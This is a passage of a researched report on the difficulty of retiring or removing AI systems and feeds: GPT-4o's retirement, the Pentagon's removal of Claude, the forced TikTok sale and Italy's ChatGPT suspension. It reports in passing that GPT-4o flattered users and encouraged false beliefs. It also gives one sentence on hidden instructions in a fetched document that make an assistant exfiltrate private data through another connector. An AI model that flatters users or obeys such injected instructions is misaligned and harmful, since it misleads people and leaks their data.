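The relationship and the shared history are the reasons most closely tied to past use. Of the posts that gave a reason, 41% gave at least one of these two, counting the 1,627 posts that gave both only once. This percentage is only a rough guide to what existing users lose in a transition, because the "trust" category includes emotional support, which a newcomer could also have received. Many of the other reasons would also apply to newcomers, or concern fairness rather than a loss in use.

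Wu's sample has the same bias towards committed campaigners, and the checks on the automated sorting are unfinished. So far, one person has recoded 200 posts for reasons only, and the results showed moderate to good agreement with a panel of five language models.

Posting peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and did not reverse its decision. The number of posts therefore can't explain why the campaign succeeded in August but failed in February.

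### Japanese and English reactions

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. About 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, versus 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the company.

Naito suggested that Japanese culture places more weight on relationships, but did not test this explanation. The posts came from a keyword search, so the two samples may represent different kinds of user. The language of a post is also not a reliable sign of where the user lives. Even among English posts from the same month, Naito found attachment in 38% and Lai in 27%, so the result depends on how researchers search for posts and define attachment.

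Naito argues from this that developers have a limited period in which to change a model before attachment makes changes difficult, and that this period may be shorter in some places. That is plausible, but posts from two days can't show how attachment grew. OpenAI also didn't treat Japan differently, so the comparison can't show whether users who are more attached get more concessions.

### The users' case that they lost something

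People who protested the removal of GPT-4o did not accept that GPT-5 was better. Some had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded and had built creative or business routines around it. One described it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less imaginative, or so unpleasant to talk to that they didn't care whether it was more intelligent.

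People who regarded GPT-4o as a companion did not see a more capable model as a replacement. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others regretted not having been able to say goodbye. ITHome, citing Forbes, reported that some autistic users had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words.

Paying customers also objected that OpenAI had made the choice for them. Wu argues that an update can improve a service on average but make it worse for some people, and that a company's usual tests may not detect this. Users know what they use a model for, but few companies measure this before retiring one.

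These reports of loss are credible, but they don't establish that keeping GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it, since someone can miss a model that flattered them or encouraged a false belief. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred flattering advice, which also made them less willing to repair a relationship. Still, we shouldn't assume that everyone who missed GPT-4o missed its flattery.

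### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, including ones with a grieving person and a lonely retiree, and ran each five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
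|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores of the three models did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting danger but more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. GPT-4o's most dangerous lapse came when a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. Its average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

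This is evidence that replacing GPT-4o could protect some vulnerable people, at some cost in the safety of advice. It is weaker evidence that users were wrong about empathy:

- GPT-5-mini is a small model. Keeman and Keeman did not test GPT-5.2, which most former GPT-4o users had moved to by February, or the full GPT-5 that people complained about in August.
- The first author's company owns the automated judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts.
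- Empathy scores were already close to 9 out of 10 for every model, so the test may have missed differences that users notice.
- The users' messages were fixed in advance, and the models had no memory of earlier conversations. A test like this can't detect the loss of a familiar manner or a shared history.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remember GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality. The empathy scores give this little support, since GPT-4o's varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than o4-mini's. A better test would have former GPT-4o users and people who had never used it talk to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini without knowing which was which. If only the former users preferred GPT-4o, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

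### Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI

Companion apps had already faced the same problem. Replika users create an AI friend or partner. About 37% of users in a Harvard Business School study, cited by Keeman and Keeman, described theirs as a partner. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay. Lai summarises research in which users experienced the removal as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company.

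Replika partly reversed the change in March 2023 by letting people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. It did not offer this option to newcomers, who might also have enjoyed erotic roleplay but had no existing relationship to lose. Replika thus treated the loss of relationships built through past use as the reason to weaken its correction, though it may also have wanted to keep subscribers who had paid for the feature.

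The companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, which ended the service rather than repairing a fault in it. Jaime Banks, whose study Lai discusses, found that users described the loss as deletion, departure or death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others thought it could not exist outside Soulmate. Users' attachment could do little to prevent the closure, because the owner was giving up the service.

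In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe distress. Some teenagers complained or posted farewells to their characters, but the company went ahead, phasing in the restriction over the following month. The lawsuits had made it costly to leave the chats open, and the restriction did not apply to adults.

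| Change | Company's response to users' objections |
|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic roleplay, 2023 | Partly reversed, for existing users only |
| Soulmate closes, 2023 | Not reversed |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, August 2025 | Reversed within days for paying users |
| OpenAI reroutes sensitive chats, September 2025 | Held firm |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, late 2025 | Held firm |
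| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Held firm |

Both reversals followed sudden changes that affected paying adults. The companies did not reverse changes when they were closing the service, facing lawsuits, or withdrawing something that few people still used. Six changes are too few to separate these causes, and they are the ones that attracted attention. Anthropic, for instance, shut down three Claude 3 models in July 2025, two months after announcing their retirement. About 200 people attended a mock funeral for the models in San Francisco, and the models stayed retired.

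### Prevention, delay or only protest

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it for paying users, and completed the removal 190 days after the first attempt. The reversal delayed the retirement, but neither user campaign prevented it, and the February campaign led to no reversal. Replika's older users, by contrast, won a lasting exemption.

OpenAI said people needed time to move their work, so by its own account dependence was one cause of the delay. Another was that users liked GPT-4o's style and resented losing the choice. Some of the delay may have been the transition period that OpenAI should have offered at the start. If it had given two months' notice, as Anthropic did, GPT-4o would have left ChatGPT in early October. That would account for about two of the six months, and the other four need another explanation.

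The delay probably left some people exposed to a less safe model, but rerouting reduced that risk from September. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm GPT-4o did during the delay, or how much distress the slower retirement avoided.

OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personalities of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If these models became friendlier without becoming more flattering, the users' objections improved the correction. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion. Users may therefore accept a warmer successor more easily, but their attachment to it may make it harder to retire.

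How long a model stays in service could affect users' attachment to it as much as its warmth does. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 was retired in March 2026, after about four months. Users have less time to grow attached to a model retired so soon, but they have to adapt to a new one more often.

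## Government orders to remove an AI system or a feed

OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o within days because removing it had been OpenAI's own decision. A government can order a removal that neither the supplier nor the users want, and the time the removal takes gives some idea of how hard the system is to give up. Three such orders are well documented: the Pentagon's order to stop using Claude, the US law that required TikTok's sale or removal, and Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. They are only rough natural experiments, because each government set its own deadline and could move it.

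### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both positions. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations and insisted on access for every lawful purpose.

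On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence work.

The courts have split over that label. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the second covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training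 Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under the second law. The dissenting judge said Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

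Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep Claude, so the case is evidence about how hard the system was to remove, whichever court was right about the label.

### How six months became seven

Hegseth said the six months would allow "a seamless transition", and Trump wrote "We don't need it". But ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, citing Axios, reported that defence officials expected the removal to be complex because Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

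| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months, until 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo to military leaders allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
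| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed. The deadlines reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) account for most of the difference. The first memo added six days because its deadline ran from the memo's own date, and the second added 27 by restarting the count. The last six days passed between the final deadline and the Pentagon's announcement.

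The second memo is dated the day a court injunction against the original measures took effect, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It also no longer describes Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Officials have not explained the change. They may have rewritten the order for legal reasons, or they may have welcomed the extra month because units needed it.

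Multiple people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, said the time taken showed that AI systems are "not just plug and play". That is a reasonable explanation for the seven months as a whole, but a weaker one for the 39-day overrun, most of which came from changes to the deadline.

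### Integration and missing alternatives

Much of the integration was in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. It puts satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, where officers can pick a target and order a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the system has about 80,000 users. Claude powered its language-model functions, such as answering questions about uploaded documents. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but few models were available on classified networks.

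Palantir would have to rebuild prompts and automated workflows in Maven that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report carried by Military Times in March. Joe Saunders, who heads a defence contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

Maven seems to have moved off Claude much faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources described continued use of Claude for intelligence work, including through Maven, but did not say when its use in Maven ended. Both accounts can be true if the last users reached Claude by a route other than Maven.

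The delay was partly because the Pentagon had no approved substitute for Claude. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified use, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

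A first-time buyer would have faced the same wait for approval, so the wait was not strictly a result of switching models. But past use may still have contributed to it, because the Pentagon might have prepared a second model earlier if the first had not been working so well.

Contractors also had the problem of finding Claude inside other firms' software. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use of Claude, and another month to remove it. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said a supplier might struggle to rule out open-source code written by Anthropic (Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). The Pentagon's October statement covered the department's own use, but not whether every contractor had finished removing Claude.

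### Preference, war and the hope of a settlement

Many staff thought Claude was better. One contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and an official said people had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in Excel. Switching away from Claude meant giving up that advantage, though it may have shrunk as rivals improved. By September Michael was saying Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had a clear interest in presenting the switch as a success.

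Integration explains only part of the continued use. The clearest sign of this is Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos during the dispute. Nobody could have built workflows on it before the February order, so people must have wanted it for what it could do.

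The war gave commanders another reason to wait. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and the military was using Claude to sort intelligence reports. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that units could apply for an exemption if a critical activity had "no viable alternative". Disruption is more dangerous during a war, so an army would hesitate to replace even a system it had installed a month earlier. This makes it hard to separate the war's effect from that of integration.

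Some people also expected the order to lapse. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would drag out the removal and bet on a settlement. Contractors considered dismantling Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Michael himself emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close". Waiting therefore made sense even for a unit that could have switched easily, although a unit with more to rebuild had more to gain from a settlement.

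Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, had agreed only in August 2025 to supply these agencies with a government version of Claude, so most had little time to build on it.

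Trump had also given the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, which not every agency got, and the civilian agencies were not fighting a war. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of integration. It also doesn't show that the quick removals caused little disruption, since nobody published an account of the work they interrupted. The removals were also brief, with the General Services Administration restoring Claude on 3 April, after the injunction.

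The Pentagon's records could give a better estimate, because its units all faced the same order and could all hope for the same settlement. If units that had built more on Claude took longer to stop using it, even among those with no part in the war, integration would be the likely reason.

### TikTok's year past the deadline

TikTok chooses short videos for each user with a recommendation algorithm developed by its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or to influence what they saw. In April 2024, Congress passed a law giving ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's US business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was in progress.

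| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | President Biden signs the law |
| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds it unanimously |
| 18–19 January 2025 | TikTok shuts down for US users and returns in less than a day |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump suspends enforcement for 75 days |
| April to September 2025 | Trump issues four more orders, which extend the suspension to January 2026 |
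| 22 January 2026 | ByteDance and a group of investors complete a deal |

The deal closed 368 days after the law's deadline. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US app stores for about four weeks, until mid-February 2025. During that time the law mainly affected people who didn't yet have the app, because existing users could go on using it.

An obvious explanation for the delay is the number of Americans who used TikTok, which the company put at 170 million. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020, but after the 2024 election he said he had a warm spot for it and credited it with helping him win young voters. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that support for a ban fell from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025.

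But the same audience had failed to stop the law. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to phone their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. The House committee handling the bill approved it the same day by 50 votes to none. In India, TikTok had about 200 million users when the government banned it in June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border. The service stopped working there within days, and the ban became permanent. A large audience may make politicians reluctant to remove a feed, but a determined government can still do it.

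Trump had other reasons to delay. He objected that a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people, and he could use TikTok in trade negotiations with China. China could also block a sale, because its export rules have required government approval for the sale of recommendation algorithms since 2020. A deal was close in April 2025, but by Trump's account China withheld its approval after he announced new tariffs, a delay that had little to do with American users.

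Free speech explains the early resistance to banning TikTok better than the later delay in enforcing a ban. A federal judge blocked Montana's ban in 2023, partly because it probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the national law two days before the deadline, so free speech was no longer a legal obstacle when Trump began suspending enforcement, though it remained a political argument against a ban.

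Even if the size of TikTok's audience influenced Trump, it does not measure how dependent people were. Politicians hear complaints from people who would miss a good product as well as from people who have built on it. Some students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues would have paid for a joint exit from TikTok, but even they might have complained about a ban, because people seldom expect a government to remove every competing app as well.

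### What the deal did about the algorithm

Under its new owners, the app still depends partly on ByteDance. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15% of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. ByteDance keeps 19.9% and the advertising and shopping businesses. It licenses its recommendation algorithm to the joint venture, which agreed to retrain it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision.

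The law had required a more complete separation from ByteDance, with no cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. Some members of Congress questioned whether a licence meets that condition, but Trump formally determined that it does. In terms of the four-step argument, this correction came late and was probably also weakened.

User dependence is only one possible reason for the weakening. Investors wanted the algorithm because it made TikTok attractive to both new and existing users, and China would not allow an outright sale. Existing users would also have lost their accumulated recommendations if their feeds had started empty, but the buyers could have avoided much of that loss by keeping the viewing histories and training a different algorithm on them.

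Retraining on American users' data may also preserve some of the old feed's influence. The data records what people watched and whom they followed while ByteDance's algorithm chose what to show them, so the algorithm's choices could carry over to the new feed, as happened in the experiment on X. If the feed was manipulated as Congress feared, a model trained on this data could reproduce some of the effects without further instruction from ByteDance.

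### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must immediately stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a request that users confirm their age.

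The Italian order took effect without delay. ChatGPT was four months old, few organisations had built anything on it, and OpenAI could block Italian internet addresses from its own servers. The suspension also led to a correction, because OpenAI changed the service in order to restore access in Italy.

Because Italy's ban on ChatGPT was sudden, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could measure its effect on work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% relative to the other countries in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google searches and network data showed more interest in tools that hide a user's location, which people in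 Italy could use to reach ChatGPT.

A two-day drop followed by a recovery looks more like a brief disruption while programmers adjusted than the loss of a useful tool, whose effects should have lasted as long as the ban. But if programmers recovered by using a workaround to get ChatGPT back, the data can't show how they would have managed without it. The drop is also surprisingly large for a chatbot that many programmers had barely started to use.

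Kreitmeir and Raschky's later work gives a reason to distrust the 50% figure, because it found that losing the chatbot did not hurt every user. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, from 2024, examined the quantity and quality of code written by more than 36,000 GitHub users. In the short term, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Early ChatGPT made many mistakes, so losing it may have helped people who could not spot them.

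A national order is easier to evade than a developer's own retirement of a model. Italy could stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there, but users could still reach it by connecting through another country. People who wanted GPT-4o in 2026 could not do this, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from ChatGPT everywhere. The users who most need a correction may also be the ones who take the trouble to evade it.

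### How much retention had to do with it

| Order | Original deadline | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Claude | 27 August 2026 | Use ended, by the Pentagon's account | 39 days |
| US law on TikTok | 19 January 2025 | Partial sale, algorithm licensed from ByteDance | 368 days |
| Italy and ChatGPT | Immediate | Suspended, then restored with changes | None |

Claude's place in the Pentagon had little to do with any measurable retention target. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter a model after deployment there, so it couldn't have tested which versions brought military users back. Anthropic had also offered to help with a transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier. Claude became hard to remove because it was on classified networks first, staff found it useful, and both Palantir's and the military's developers built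 on it. People can come to depend on an AI product in this way even if nobody optimizes it for retention.

TikTok fits the retention argument much better. In 2021 the journalist Ben Smith described an internal document that named retention and time spent as the two measures the company optimized its feed for. This optimization presumably helped TikTok reach 170 million Americans, and so gave any president more reason to avoid a ban. But no one can tell how large the audience would have been with a feed tuned for something else, and the negotiations with China might have delayed the sale of a much smaller app too.

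Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT came too soon after the product's public release to test the effect of years of tuning for user retention. The same order today would interrupt services that people and companies have built on for years, so officials might hesitate to make it immediate, or might not issue it at all. Not issuing it would be the most complete kind of failure to correct a system, but no one could measure the delay because there would be no deadline.

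## Measures that make AI systems easier to replace or change

Officials who hesitate to remove an AI system because people have built too much on it can try to reduce the disruption in advance. They can make it easier to leave a supplier, keep an alternative ready, discourage developers from making people dependent on their products, or give users time to adjust before a model is withdrawn. Most of these measures are very new, so researchers have measured the effects of very few.

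### Switching rights in Europe

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to leave their provider. According to PYMNTS, a provider can demand at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, most providers may not charge for switching. Some have already cut their fees. TechRound reports that Google charges nothing for some transfers between clouds that a customer uses in parallel, while Microsoft charges for them at cost.

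The ban covers only the old supplier's charges for the move. Playtech's hypothetical firm spent its money on staff time and on running both platforms at once, so the ban would hardly help it. The firm might have more to pay, because a supplier can still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. A penalty of one month's fee (€6,000) would lengthen its payback time from 16 months to 19.

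It is also unclear which AI products the rules cover. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, lawyers still dispute whether many software subscriptions count as "data processing services". The EU Council's compromise draft of the amendments would exempt smaller providers, and services largely adapted to one customer, from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The European Commission presents such exemptions as a way to simplify the law for businesses. Adapted services are probably the hardest to leave, so the exemption would remove help where customers need it most. But a small supplier may have set its price assuming the customer would stay for the whole contract.

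The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to let consumers move their data elsewhere for free, continuously and in real time if they wish. The law can cover virtual assistants, but the European Commission's first designations in 2023 included none, although they did include TikTok and Instagram. People who leave either of those platforms can take their data but can't bring their friends with them, and fear of missing out was the main reason students gave for staying. A list of followed accounts may also carry the old algorithm's influence into the new feed, as it did on X.

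### Moving memories between assistants

Developers have built their own tools for moving between chatbots, mainly to win customers from rivals. Claude's memory import gives the user a prompt to paste into ChatGPT, which then writes a summary of what it has stored about the user. The user pastes that summary into Claude, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. Google announced a similar feature for Gemini in *Make the switch* (2026). Gemini also accepts a file of past chats, which can take up to a day to arrive, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

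These tools remove much of the work of explaining everything again. They probably do less to address attachment, since adding memory barely affected most measures of attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. For example, the user who said his companion was not Rui without GPT-4o would have gained little from a page of facts about himself.

Importing a chatbot's summary into a new assistant can also carry over the old chatbot's faults. If a chatbot has agreed for months that a user's sister is manipulative, its summary may list this as a fact, and the new assistant will start from that assumption. A user who switches to escape flattery would do better to read the summary and delete such judgements before importing it.

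The sister has not agreed to any of this, and two companies now hold her details instead of one. Facebook once let people pass their friends' details to outside apps. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and Facebook estimated that the data of up to 87 million people reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Moving a chat history is much safer because it goes to one company that the user has chosen, but it may contain medical and family secrets that people would not put on a Facebook profile. Privacy law may also have held back a portability tool in Europe, the region with the strongest portability law. Times of AI's *Google Gemini Can Now Import Your ChatGPT and Claude Chats* reports that Google left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of the launch because of local data rules.

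No published study shows whether people who can import their memories switch more often, or whether their old assistant then improves.

### Shared connections

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The owner of a calendar or database writes one small program that lists what the software can do, and any assistant that follows the standard can read the list and request an action. Connecting 5 assistants to 20 tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 connectors without a standard, but only 5 + 20 = 25 pieces of software with one. A firm that changes assistants can keep all 20 tool programs.

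The standard does not carry over prompts, fine-tuning or staff routines, and most companies in VentureBeat's survey still needed weeks to swap a model when it was already in wide use. Easy connections also encourage a company to connect more of its systems to AI. This could make it easier for the company to leave any one supplier but harder to work without AI. The connections also create a security problem, because instructions hidden in a document that the assistant fetches through one connector can cause it to send private data out through another.

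### Near-free AI for the US government

In August 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The deals are part of OneGov, a programme in which the GSA negotiates for the whole government. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

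Ask Sage, which helps organisations work with different AI products, formally protested against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals within weeks. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, predicted lock-in and complained that nobody knew what would happen in "year two, three, four or five", according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Michael Garland, a procurement lawyer, adds that the deals generally covered the chat window but not the programming interface, which an agency would need to send each task to the supplier that suits it best. He notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs now pays Microsoft $930 million a year, and suggests that a $1 deal might end up like this after 30 years. He does not separate what the department pays for useful software from what it pays because leaving is hard, which weakens the comparison.

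In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests over federal contracts, dismissed the protests against the General Services Administration's $1 generative AI deals. The decision on the OpenAI deal, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), treats it as a change to an existing contract, which GAO does not review. GAO also found that Ask Sage lacked standing, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). GAO did not rule on whether the deals create lock-in.

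Agencies had good reasons to accept. A nearly free year let them learn about AI by using it, much as the paid trial let Google users learn about Bing. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, said the deals had been tremendous for proving value. An agency could try all three products for $2.47, so it had no financial reason to settle on one. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, civilian agencies could already get ChatGPT and Gemini on similar terms. In *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), the GSA also credits the programme with consistent terms and standard licences across agencies.

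The GSA puts the savings from AI tools at $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. If it calculated the savings from list prices, the total includes licences that agencies would never have bought at those prices.

The cheap year ended differently for each supplier.

| Product | Price from August 2025 | Terms announced in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028, no minimum spend |
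| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage, no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Old deal extended to 28 February 2027 |

An agency whose use would cost $1 million at OpenAI's list prices now pays $500,000 instead of $1. This fits the pricing pattern in Farrell and Klemperer's model. But a supplier ending an expensive promotion would also raise its price, even if no customers were locked in. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that state, local and tribal governments can buy at the same discount. Many of them are new customers, so OpenAI has a reason to keep the offer attractive. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes Anthropic's new terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports Google's second extension.

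The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects the higher prices to cause "a significant slowdown" in federal AI use over eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. If he is right, many agencies can cut back more easily than Chaillan feared. But they might stop asking chatbots casual questions and still keep the few systems they have built their work around. It would be useful to compare how many agencies drop or replace an AI system already part of a working process with how many new customers buy one for the same purpose at the new price.

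Under the new terms, suppliers also earn more when staff use their systems more, whereas under a flat $1 fee every extra question cost them money. Justin Herman of Cognition, an AI company that sells to agencies, recommended fixed prices tied to results instead, partly to avoid dependence on one supplier.

### Exit terms and fallbacks

The White House had told agencies to guard against lock-in four months before the OneGov deals. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires AI contracts to include protections such as portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. It also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance. The memo applies to solicitations from 30 September 2025, so it did not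 cover the original deals, which were made a few weeks earlier. It also exempts national security systems, so it probably would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on classified networks.

The GSA added a more detailed clause for its own purchases of language models, effective 19 October 2026. Suppliers must let agencies export government data in open or standard formats and must not obstruct a move to another service (Legal 500, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can suspend a model at any time, whereas an earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. The GSA could withdraw the clause, which is a policy that has not yet gone through formal rulemaking.

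It also caps what a supplier owes for dismantling a system at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure. If an agency had placed a $2 million order and removal cost $700,000, the supplier would pay at most $500,000 and the agency at least $200,000. The agency therefore still has some reason to keep a bad system, although a supplier that faced unlimited liability might charge everyone more.

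When a contract ends, the supplier must delete fine-tuned weights, embeddings and indexes unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This protects government data, but it also destroys parts the old system needs to run. If an agency discovers a month later that the replacement doesn't work, it would have to rebuild those parts to return to the old system. It could avoid this by delaying the deletion until the new system has handled real work for a while. Garland doubts that exit terms can help much with the parts that matter most, such as fine-tuned models, even if the agency owns them.

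Contract terms help only if there is another system to switch to. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the chains of companies behind AI products lack the redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. The GSA's own chatbot reduces this problem by offering models from several developers, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* describes. USAi, the related platform for other agencies, was free until September 2026 and now charges a fee plus the cost of use, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

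A fallback works best if staff rehearse it, for instance by running one day a month on the second system or by hand. Rehearsals cost money in every year when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a hospital would spend $12,000 a year on them, and that a sudden withdrawal of its AI system would cost $100,000 without a fallback and $20,000 with one. The rehearsals pay for themselves only if the yearly chance of a withdrawal exceeds

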